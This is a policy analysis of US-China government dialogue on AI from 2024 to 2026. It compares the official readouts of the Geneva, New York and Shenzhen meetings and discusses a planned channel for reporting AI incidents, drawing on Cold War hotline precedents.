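Sullivan and Wang met again in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), an official said the AI talks would probably take place in the spring but had no date yet, whereas the drugs working group would start on 30 January. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) also placed the talks in the spring, but called them the first meeting of a "dialogue mechanism", which implies a series. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang confirmed the plan in Beijing in April, and both governments announced the meeting on 13 May, the day before it took place.

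The announced agendas differed slightly. The White House said the two sides would discuss how each government understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI. American officials said the talks would also cover each country's definitions of "risk" and "safety", its domestic approach, and international governance (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed China's topics as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". An American official, quoted in NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024), used almost the same phrase to refer to Washington's worries about how Beijing used AI. The phrase also left China room to raise export controls.

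American officials also told reporters that the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research, and that American "technology protection policies", which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation", as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (2024). The officials expected no joint statement. They would not say whether they would prioritize a pledge to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the State Department had been pressing China to make.

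These exclusions probably helped protect the administration from the charge that it was bargaining away its chip policy. But they also removed cooperation and relief from export controls, the two things Beijing had shown at Woodside that it wanted. The Chinese delegation could still hear American concerns, argue for a larger United Nations role and protest, and its government's readout suggests that it spent much of the day doing so.

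### Who was in the room

Two officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments.

Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to a translation of the ministry's readout in Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter. The delegation included people from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

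### The two readouts

The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the official English version of the Chinese text, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). CGTN is China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, and "PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.

| Matter | American readout | Chinese readout |
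|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | Risks, global governance, "other issues of concern" and AI's part in economic development |
| Benefits of AI | Should reach rich and poor countries; depend on systems being safe, secure and trustworthy | People come first; the technology should be beneficial, safe and fair |
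| International rules | Keep building a global consensus | The UN as the "main channel", with a framework that has broad support |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
| Points reported as shared | None beyond the exchange itself | AI brings opportunities and risks; both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed |
| What comes next | The United States sees a need for open lines of communication | No next step |

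The Geneva readouts show very little agreement. Only the Chinese one records a shared view, which is that AI has good and bad sides. The closest American sentence, on open lines of communication, gives only the US view. If a point counts as agreed only when both readouts contain it, Geneva produced no new agreement. Both readouts refer to the presidents' earlier decision to hold talks, and both governments wanted AI to be safe and to help development, but each had already said so at home.

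The two sides also had different complaints. Washington objected to how China used AI, while Beijing objected to US limits on China's access to it. The United States had ruled out bargaining over those limits, and there is no sign that China offered anything on its use of AI.

### Telling an exchange of positions from a negotiation

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) define negotiation as one side giving something up in return for action by the other. They argue that AI talks should avoid negotiation and stick to sharing methods. A published text usually gives some idea of whether a meeting was a negotiation or an exchange of methods.

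The wording of official statements helps distinguish an exchange of positions from a successful negotiation. After an exchange of positions, a statement describes each delegation separately, with verbs such as "emphasised", "reiterated" and "raised concerns". After a successful negotiation, it describes "the two sides" as agreeing to do something definite, often by a certain date, and the other government's statement includes the same commitment in nearly the same words. "Candid" is diplomats' usual word for open disagreement. References to earlier promises are weak evidence of a new agreement, because delegations can always reaffirm what their presidents said.

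By these tests, the Geneva meeting was an exchange of positions, as American officials had said it would be. Neither side had come to make an agreement, so it would be unfair to fault the meeting for not producing one.

Readouts can also omit a negotiation. According to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), the one-sentence statement on AI and nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi issued in Lima in November 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. Those talks must have been under way during the Bangkok meeting in January and Sullivan's visit to Beijing in August, but neither government mentioned them in its readout of either meeting.

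### Why no second round took place

Sullivan travelled to Beijing on 27 August 2024. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reported that the two sides had agreed to a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". CGTN (2024) reported that Yang, who had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, told reporters the round would take place "in due course". The American statements were vaguer. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk, and Sullivan spoke of work "towards another round".

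A Chinese journalist then asked what the administration hoped to achieve with China before January. According to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan named further progress on drugs and deeper military communication, and listed risks to manage, such as Taiwan and the South China Sea, but did not mention AI in his answer.

The usual explanation for what happened next is the change of administration. Sullivan has said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested", which he attributed to a more laissez-faire view of AI. Within a week of the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Biden's officials could do little about it, and one of them said before the August trip that the next administration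 would decide how to use the channels it inherited.

This explains 2025 well enough, but Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva. Scheduling seems to have been part of the reason for the gap in 2024. Sullivan and Wang, who had arranged the first round, tried to meet about once a quarter, but after Bangkok they could not find a date until late August. As a result, they did not agree on a second round until more than three months after the first. The first round had taken six months to arrange, and at the same pace the second would have taken place in late February 2025, five weeks after Trump took office.

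China's lower urgency probably also mattered, since a government that expects a long process has little reason to hurry before an American election. This is Sullivan's interpretation, and he is not a neutral source. Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly explained why the round did not take place.

### Was Geneva worth holding?

Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but he calls holding it an important step and says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Neither readout lists those areas. Some Chinese commentators were also positive. Peng (2024), in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, called the talks "a good beginning", and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that both governments were satisfied despite the lack of decisions. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth,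 professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) praised the exchange but also reported experts' complaints that American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation.

Sullivan described the Lima statement to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal". By his own timetable, work on the statement had begun by November 2023, six months before the Geneva meeting. The Geneva talks may have helped that work along, but they can't have started it. This weakens what would be the best evidence that the meeting was useful, namely that it made the Lima statement possible.

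Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a harsher account. They said the Americans' high hopes ended abruptly when the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting "a mismatch" between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, which they say pulled the discussion towards politics and trade. They advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

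The published lists only partly support this account. China sent people from its science and industry ministries and from the agency that regulates its chatbots, so its delegation had some relevant expertise, while Chhabra and Center were policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which is hard to reconcile with either readout or with the absence of defence officials from both lists.

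The two sides differed much more clearly in who led them and with what instructions. Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate in August 2024, noted that Chhabra and Center both worked mainly on emerging technology, which suited an American approach built around specific risks. Geopolitechs judged from China's delegation that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as part of its relations with the United States, much like talks on climate change, with AI safety second. Yang's job covered the whole relationship, so export controls were as proper a subject for him as any other. Changing that would have required different instructions from Beijing, or an American willingness to discuss the controls elsewhere at the same time, rather than more engineers in his delegation.

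Former American officials disagree about why the Chinese side dismissed the larger risks. Sullivan thinks the indifference was mostly real, because Chinese leaders were less convinced that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task and so found talk of losing control of it rather abstract. He adds that they tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts the Chinese side was as uninterested or ignorant of the risks as it claimed. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. A briefing on what the newest models can do might change minds in Beijing if Sullivan is right, but would mostly give Beijing information if Remler is.

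Helen Toner, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, proposed at the time to judge the talks by whether they would "continue into the future". The Geneva meeting failed that test, since no further AI round followed. It was still worth a day of officials' time, because it showed Washington what Beijing would raise and how little the two sides had settled by talking about "safety". The claim that the meeting opened contact is weaker, both because no further round followed and because Sullivan and Wang were already in contact.

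### Recognising a stalled dialogue early

A missing date alone is a weak sign that talks will not happen. The two governments had not set one in January 2024 either, but both had named a season, and the talks took place. By August they offered only "an appropriate time". Officials have probably stopped working towards a meeting when its promised time becomes vaguer from one readout to the next.

It also helps to have a known contact on each side for arranging the next round. Yang was still speaking for China on the AI talks in August. On the American side, Chhabra worked on the president's staff and Center held his post in an acting capacity, so neither could be counted on to be there a year later. None of the August statements named anyone on either side who would prepare a second round. The same Chinese readout did identify, by post, two theatre commanders who were to hold a video call,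 and they spoke about two weeks later.

The AI talks had no working group from the start. In their readout of Woodside, Chinese officials mentioned the AI talks and the counternarcotics group in the same sentence. The counternarcotics group had a starting date by January, and by August an American official could point to new Chinese controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl. The AI talks had no staff who met between rounds and no list of tasks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) calls such arrangements "bureaucratic scaffolding" and finds that the two governments still lacked them when they prepared to try again.

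A working group does not guarantee that talks will continue. China suspended counternarcotics cooperation in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But when a working group stops meeting, someone has to explain the cancelled meeting. In 2024 the two governments had not set a date for a second round of AI talks, so neither had to announce a cancellation.

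## Restarting the talks in 2026 and choosing who leads them

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to reopen government talks on AI, and their trade officials held the first session in New York four months later. Using trade officials solved the scheduling problem that had hurt the first attempt, because Bessent and He Lifeng already met regularly and had their presidents' attention. But these officials had little technical knowledge of AI and also had a tariff dispute to settle. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, Washington time, and Beijing published its own on 26 September. The two accounts match closely enough to count as an agreement to keep talking, but their passages on AI do not say who will lead the dialogue.

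### The 2025 gap and the meeting in Busan

The Trump administration held no official talks on AI with China in 2025. A tariff war took up most of the two governments' time, and Bessent and He met to keep it from escalating. Their first round was in Geneva in May, a year after the AI talks in the same city. They met again in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. They discussed tariffs, rare earths, export controls and the sale of TikTok.

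Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office. AI was a low priority for both sides. China's account of the meeting listed it as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious disease. The deal that the White House published two days later covered tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans.

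Scholars and former officials made a similar distinction that week in a non-official dialogue on the digital economy, which ended on the day the presidents met. In the consensus text, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), they saw high-level negotiation as a possible way forward on tariffs, rare earths and market access. On AI, they agreed only that some risks were too large for any one country to handle, "creating space for cooperation".

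The Busan meeting mattered to the later AI talks mainly because the presidents endorsed a one-year trade truce there, which gave the two trade teams a reason to keep meeting. Their negotiators had worked out the truce in Kuala Lumpur.

### What the presidents agreed in Beijing

China's Foreign Ministry made the plainest official statement about the AI discussions at the May 2026 summit, four days after the summit ended. Answering a question, spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo added that the two countries should work together to develop AI and improve its governance. He did not give a date or agenda, or name an official to lead the dialogue.

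The White House presented the summit mostly as a set of economic deals. Its fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with the agreement on strategic stability and Xi's planned visit in the autumn, and its full title refers to workers, farmers and industry. Guo's statement and Bessent's remarks to American reporters that month are better sources on what the presidents agreed on AI.

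Specialists expected little to come of the summit's results on technology. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis who contributed to DigiChina's forum, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The Heritage Foundation expected later meetings to manage tensions and test commitments but not to resolve the main conflicts.

The Beijing agreement's promise of talks was about as thin as the one made at Woodside in 2023. It was more likely to produce results because Trump had already invited Xi to Washington for the autumn, and the two countries were to host the APEC and G20 summits later in the year. Officials therefore knew roughly when their presidents would next ask about progress. By contrast, Biden and Xi met only once more after Woodside, a year later, when the American election was already over.

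### New York, and what Beijing meant by "first"

He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. Bessent said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). The officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to Euronews (2026, *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns*).

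The Chinese account of the day was much shorter on this point. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), in the version China Daily published, has AI in the headline but only one sentence about it, at the end: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The rest is about trade.

Four days later, the Commerce Ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times reported. The session was the eighth round of those consultations, and the ministry was counting only meetings in its own channel. State radio repeated the qualification on 27 September, in China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). Headlines that shortened the phrase to "first dialogue on AI" gave the impression that Beijing was overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva.

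The US Treasury and China's Commerce Ministry, the two departments at the centre of the 2026 talks, are not on the White House list of agencies at Geneva, the only earlier round. Any lessons from that round would therefore have had to reach them from colleagues elsewhere. Counting the rounds afresh may also have suited both governments politically, since neither had to present the talks as a continuation of Biden's.

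### The case for the trade channel, and the case against it

In May, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two governments had two working channels, one political and diplomatic and the other between their trade teams, and that both would continue, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They could therefore have assigned the AI talks to diplomats again. It isn't publicly known why they chose the trade teams, but the choice had clear advantages.

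The trade teams held eight rounds in about sixteen months, an average of one every two months, whereas Sullivan and Wang did not meet between late January and late August 2024. The trade teams also have a deadline that forces them to meet, because their truce now runs to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026), and someone has to negotiate what follows. An AI session attached to a trade round doesn't need its own invitation, venue or announcement, so it is harder to put off quietly.

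The leaders of the trade teams also have access to both presidents. He Lifeng sat in on Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, and Bessent planned to travel there with Trump. In September the two presidents endorsed the trade teams' results and gave "instructions that they be implemented", in the words of Xinhua's list of outcomes. A technical official in either government would struggle to get such backing for a proposal on testing AI models.

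Another advantage of the trade channel is that He Lifeng can raise China's complaint about export controls in a session about trade instead of in the AI talks. The complaint took up much of the 2024 meeting in Geneva. He had no more success with it in September than his colleagues had in Geneva, because Greer kept advanced American chips out of the bargaining.

The main disadvantage is that Bessent and He lack technical expertise. Bessent ran an investment fund before he joined the government, and He's career has been in economic planning and provincial administration. Neither can judge on his own whether an account of a model's behaviour is plausible or which tests would be worth comparing. The Chinese delegation in Geneva at least included officials from technical ministries. Xinhua's report on New York names only He, Bessent and Greer, so it doesn't show whether comparable experts were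 there.

A quarrel over trade could also stop the AI talks. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* that Greer and He held a video call in early November. Greer's office said he had pressed China to carry out its promises on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, while Xinhua reported that the Chinese side had complained about American economic restrictions. If a call like that went badly enough for one side to cancel the next round, the AI session would probably be cancelled too.

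Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging concessions. That works for tariffs, but an official who treats a warning about a dangerous model as a concession may withhold it until he gets something in return. There is no sign that either side has done this, though it would be hard to detect because neither would disclose it.

On balance, the trade channel was a good way to restart the talks, because Bessent and He can set dates and get decisions from the presidents. It is poorly suited to detailed work such as comparing test methods or agreeing on what an alert should contain. That work needs a group of specialists who meet between the trade rounds and would keep meeting if a round failed.

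It is also unclear whether the trade teams will keep responsibility for the AI talks. The Chinese list puts the trade consultations fifth and the AI Dialogue seventh, with counternarcotics between them, which suggests that Beijing no longer regards the dialogue as just another item on the trade agenda. But Bessent has remained the main American spokesman for the dialogue, and the Commerce Ministry said after New York that follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism. The first official list of delegates to a session of the AI Dialogue would show whether the trade teams still lead it.

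### Mixed messages during the state visit

On 24 September, the main day of Xi's visit, the two presidents appeared to want different things on AI. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to manage AI for good and keep its development "always under human control". The newspaper reported that this was the first time the presidents had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

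Xi was more specific in their meeting that day, saying the two sides could "continue AI dialogue" and together guard against "misuse or malicious use", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The word "continue" suggests that Xi saw the New York session as a beginning. Non-official talks had also found more common ground on misuse than on any other subject, so an American official could quote Xi when proposing it as an opening topic.

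The next day Greer played down the result. He said there was an AI dialogue but "no specific new AI developments" from the summit, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Mills writes for a small AI news site, so the quotation may not be exact. At 11:29 p.m. Washington time that night, the White House posted the fact sheet announcing the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel.

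The two statements are closer than they look. Officials had held the AI session and discussed a channel before Xi arrived, so Greer could fairly say that the presidents had added little. But Greer, the trade representative, was one of the three principals in New York, and he dismissed the subject on the day the White House announced it. A Chinese diplomat who heard him would reasonably wonder how much the subject mattered to Washington.

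Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then set a limit on the dialogue. He warned against a drift toward global governance and wrote that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. Chinese commentators, meanwhile, were describing the dialogue as a step toward global governance. Diao Daming of Renmin University told state radio that it would give global AI governance "twin-engine" leadership. On 28 September, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

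The American position seems fairly consistent. Officials may exchange information and warnings with China but may not accept limits on American AI. Trump's post is the best guide to what his negotiators can't offer. For what they can offer, the best guide is the fact sheet, because it is a prepared text and Bessent has since repeated its main points. Critics such as Representative Ro Khanna said the outcome fell short of what the moment required. That is a reasonable complaint about the policy, but different negotiators could not have fixed it.

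### Comparing the two September texts

The table compares the AI passages of the two governments' texts phrase by phrase. It uses the White House passage as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the English version of the Chinese list, which the State Council, China's cabinet, also published.

| Point | White House | Chinese list | Weight of the difference |
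|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "The two countries" | "The two sides" | None |
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agree on the establishment of" | Small |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | No agreed name |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words | None |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Small, but it affects how to judge whether they kept the date |
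| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" | None; both describe a plan |

Apart from the name, the two passages are almost identical, probably because officials settled a common English text that each government then adjusted. The Geneva readouts had much less in common. In September both texts contain the same purpose, month and plan for a channel, so this negotiation succeeded by the standards that Geneva failed to meet. The result was still modest, because "to exchange views" doesn't authorize anyone to agree on limits, and neither passage mentions testing, companies or weapons.

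The White House announced a change of name from "AI" to "super intelligence", but the Chinese list leaves it out. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", Yonhap reported. Xinhua's first short report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), appeared about six hours after the White House fact sheet, so Beijing had time to see the American term, and its choice of "AI" was almost certainly deliberate.

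AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. This difference matters more for drafting than for policy. If the American rules covered "SI incidents" and the Chinese rules covered "AI incidents", someone could later argue that an accident with an ordinary model fell outside the American version. A line stating that the terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

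Washington's text uses "established" for the dialogue, while Beijing's uses "agree on the establishment of". Read literally, the dialogue already existed in Washington's version but not yet in Beijing's. Both texts also mention the "next" exchange, which only makes sense if there had already been one. They seem to count New York as the first exchange but differ slightly on whether the institution existed yet. The two texts match on the incident channel, which the governments had only agreed to create.

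The American wording was "by November" and the Chinese wording was "in November", so an exchange in October would have met only the American one. Some readers would take "by November" to mean before the month began. The difference would have mattered if one side had held a meeting early and the other had refused to count it. November has now ended, and an exchange held that month would satisfy both the Chinese wording and the ordinary reading of the American one.

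The Chinese original, CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has "next dialogue" where the English list has "next exchange", and Xinhua's first English report has "next round". If the two presidents talked about AI for a few minutes, that would be an exchange, but few people would call it a round of a dialogue. Chinese readers therefore had more reason than American readers to expect a proper session.

Comparing texts in this way can also mislead. In the Chinese list, "the two heads of state" endorse the trade results, while "the two sides" agree on the AI Dialogue. This is poor evidence that Xi attached less weight to AI, because the first item, the agreement on the whole relationship, also begins with "the two sides". A more meaningful difference is that the presidents ordered officials to carry out the trade results, and the AI item contains no such order.

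### Bessent's speech of 10 November

At a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. The September texts mentioned an exchange of views, to which he added "best practices" for testing models and keeping people in command, The Straits Times reported. He expected new kinds of risk to need attention as the technology advanced. He warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

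So far only the American side has publicly listed testing methods as part of the dialogue's work. Shi and Liu (2026) reported Bessent's speech for Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They included the aims of guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings, but left out the testing and the warning about illusions. They also wrote "artificial intelligence" where Bessent had used the administration's term.

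More than six weeks after the White House called the dialogue established, Shi and Liu told Chinese readers that the two countries were "currently establishing" it. The wording is their paraphrase, so it doesn't prove what Bessent thought, but it fits the Chinese text of September better than the American one.

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent also described the Board of Trade in the speech. The two governments chartered the board in May and put it into operation in September, and it is more developed than the AI Dialogue. It has a defined task, choosing $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs, and a working group on barriers to farm trade. The AI Dialogue has a purpose and had a date for its next exchange, but it has no comparable public task. The comparison is a little unfair, because tariffs are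 much easier to list than risks, but it does show that the same officials can set up a working body when they want to.

The speech also shows why officials should keep comparing texts after a joint announcement. In September both governments wrote that their relationship rested on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". "Respect" had not been in the White House version in May. Diao said on state radio that it covered each country's political system, path of development and core interests, so it was a word Beijing valued. In November, Bessent described the basis as "balance and reciprocity", so "respect" was again missing from the American version, though nobody had formally withdrawn it. A phrase such as "human control" could disappear in a similar way.

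### The accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (wording from the English version). Trump said the two sides should cooperate more in "agricultural products, energy, super intelligence and other fields", and handle each other's concerns fairly.

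In Xinhua's account, Trump's sentence uses a direct Chinese translation of "super intelligence", while Xi's uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI. This was two months after the White House announced that both presidents had agreed to use the American term. The safest conclusion is that Beijing accepts Trump's use of the term but has not adopted it.

The content of the two sentences is more surprising, because it reverses the emphasis each side gave at Woodside in 2023. There the American government described the planned talks as being about danger, and the Chinese government described them as cooperation. In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xi talks about safety risks and Trump talks about cooperation, in a list that also includes farm goods and energy. That list fits talks that grew out of the trade channel, and it suggests that Trump may think of AI partly as something for the two countries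 to do business in. However, the account is a summary by Chinese state journalists, who had reason to choose Trump's friendliest words.

Xinhua's shorter English report keeps Xi's sentence on AI but leaves out Trump's. An American official who read only the English would know what Xi wanted on AI but not that Beijing had recorded Trump as proposing cooperation. The Chinese version is worth reading before the next meeting, because the Chinese delegation will probably have it to hand.

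When Bessent spoke about the Shenzhen talks the next day, he described an understanding on military decisions, which neither Chinese report mentions. If a point counts as agreed only when both governments record it, the two sides agreed on nothing firm about AI in Shenzhen beyond a shared interest in discussing it. The two presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xi also said the two countries' teams had to keep communicating, which officials could cite when asking for a date for AI talks.

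### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI Dialogue in November. There is fairly good evidence that the presidents' own meeting was the promised exchange. Yonhap interpreted the September fact sheet that way as soon as it appeared, and Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue. Both presidents then spoke about AI.

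The Chinese texts, however, refer to a "next dialogue" and "next round", which suggests a session with its own delegations. Neither Xinhua report on Shenzhen mentions such a session, but this is weak evidence that none took place. The September session got a single sentence in a report on trade talks, and a second could have received even less coverage.

Officials who could have held such a session were at the presidents' meeting. Yang and Wang list four senior Chinese officials there: Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office; Wang Yi, who heads the diplomatic channel; He Lifeng, who heads the trade channel; and Huang Kunming, the Party secretary of Guangdong province. Both channel heads therefore heard the conversation about AI. Neither is a technical official, and none of the four runs the agencies that regulate or test Chinese models. If this meeting was the exchange, it can't have included much comparison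 of testing methods.

If the governments count a conversation between presidents as a session, they can meet every deadline without any specialist attending. To judge whether the dialogue is working, officials should ask for the date of a session, the name of each delegation's leader and at least one subject discussed.

### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their governments promised in September to support each other's summits, and both presidents said they intended to attend. No plan for the AI Dialogue to meet in Miami has been confirmed. The September passages on AI contain no date after November, and the reports of Bessent's speech mention Miami only as the place where the two presidents will next meet.

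The G20 is unlikely to produce new rules on AI. The United States is hosting it and has asked the group not to govern the technology, Stan reported. That leaves the presidents' own meeting, where the most useful result would be to set a date for officials to meet and name a lead on each side. But the trade truce expires less than a month later, and Bessent and He will have to deal with that first.

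## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

By 6 December 2026 neither government had announced that the incident channel was working. Connecting two offices is simple, but the governments still have to decide which events call for a warning, how their own companies would report those events to them, and who would read messages that arrive overnight. They are most likely to use the channel if they limit it at first to short written notices about models that have acted outside their developers' control and could affect the other country.

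### What the governments have said

Bessent proposed in New York on 20 September that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to Stanciuc. He told reporters that it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", and he presented the idea as a means of communication, well short of a treaty. Chinese officials gave no public answer at the time. Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed only that AI had come up. Each government's September text has one sentence on the channel, and neither sentence defines an incident.

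In his speech on 10 November, Bessent added that either nation should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models", in Newsroom America's paraphrase of the Treasury text. In September the test had been how much harm an event could do, but under this wording it also matters whose model was involved. If a criminal gang used a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, that would be a national security event for Washington, but Beijing would have to send the alert, about a crime it might not know had happened. It is also unclear whether a model is still China's once its developer has published the weights and someone in a third country has modified it.

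The governments have still not published a threshold, a list of staff or any duty to answer an alert. Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit, as reported by AsiaOne, did not provide these details. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to an EconoTimes summary, that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

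### What earlier lines teach

Berkowitz reported that some people have likened the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, which in fact linked teleprinters. The two governments had found their ordinary communications too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells the Soviet ambassador's memory of handing urgent messages to a Western Union messenger and hoping he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. On the new line, each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to interpret a leader's words on the spot. Operators sent test messages around the clock. They encrypted the traffic with one-time tapes, random keys used once and then discarded, so neither side had to show the other its better ciphers. Leaders used the line in crises including the Arab-Israeli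 war of 1967.

Unlike the hotline agreement, a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents listed events that each side had to report. Ruhl would use it as a template for AI. The 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Bessent's phrase about "its models" puts a similar duty on the owner, which makes sense because the owner usually knows about an incident first.

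The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement set rules for American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft that met at sea. For example, crews were not to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and had to use set signals to show what they were doing. Naval officers met regularly, mostly out of public view, to go through the year's complaints, and kept meeting through the tense early 1980s. The agreement worked partly because a captain could tell whether he was breaking it, whereas an engineer would find it much harder to tell what counts as a "serious AI incident".

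The closest model for an AI channel is probably the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff exchanged notices of missile launches and other events in fixed formats and left crisis bargaining to the leaders. Most of the traffic was routine, so the staff knew the equipment worked and an incoming message did not cause alarm. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres to urgent messages about cyber incidents. They also added a phone line between senior security officials and regular exchanges between their computer emergency teams. The Obama administration reportedly used the centres in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, so officials can also use an incident line to make an accusation.

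China and the United States have two publicly known crisis lines, one between the capitals since 1998 and one between the defence departments since 2008. Ruhl cites reports that General Mark Milley used the defence line in 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a surprise attack. But on 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, but the call still needed a senior official's agreement, and Beijing could protest by refusing.

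### What counts as an incident

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two sides to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. They could choose among at least four tests for what counts as one.

| An alert is due when | What it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
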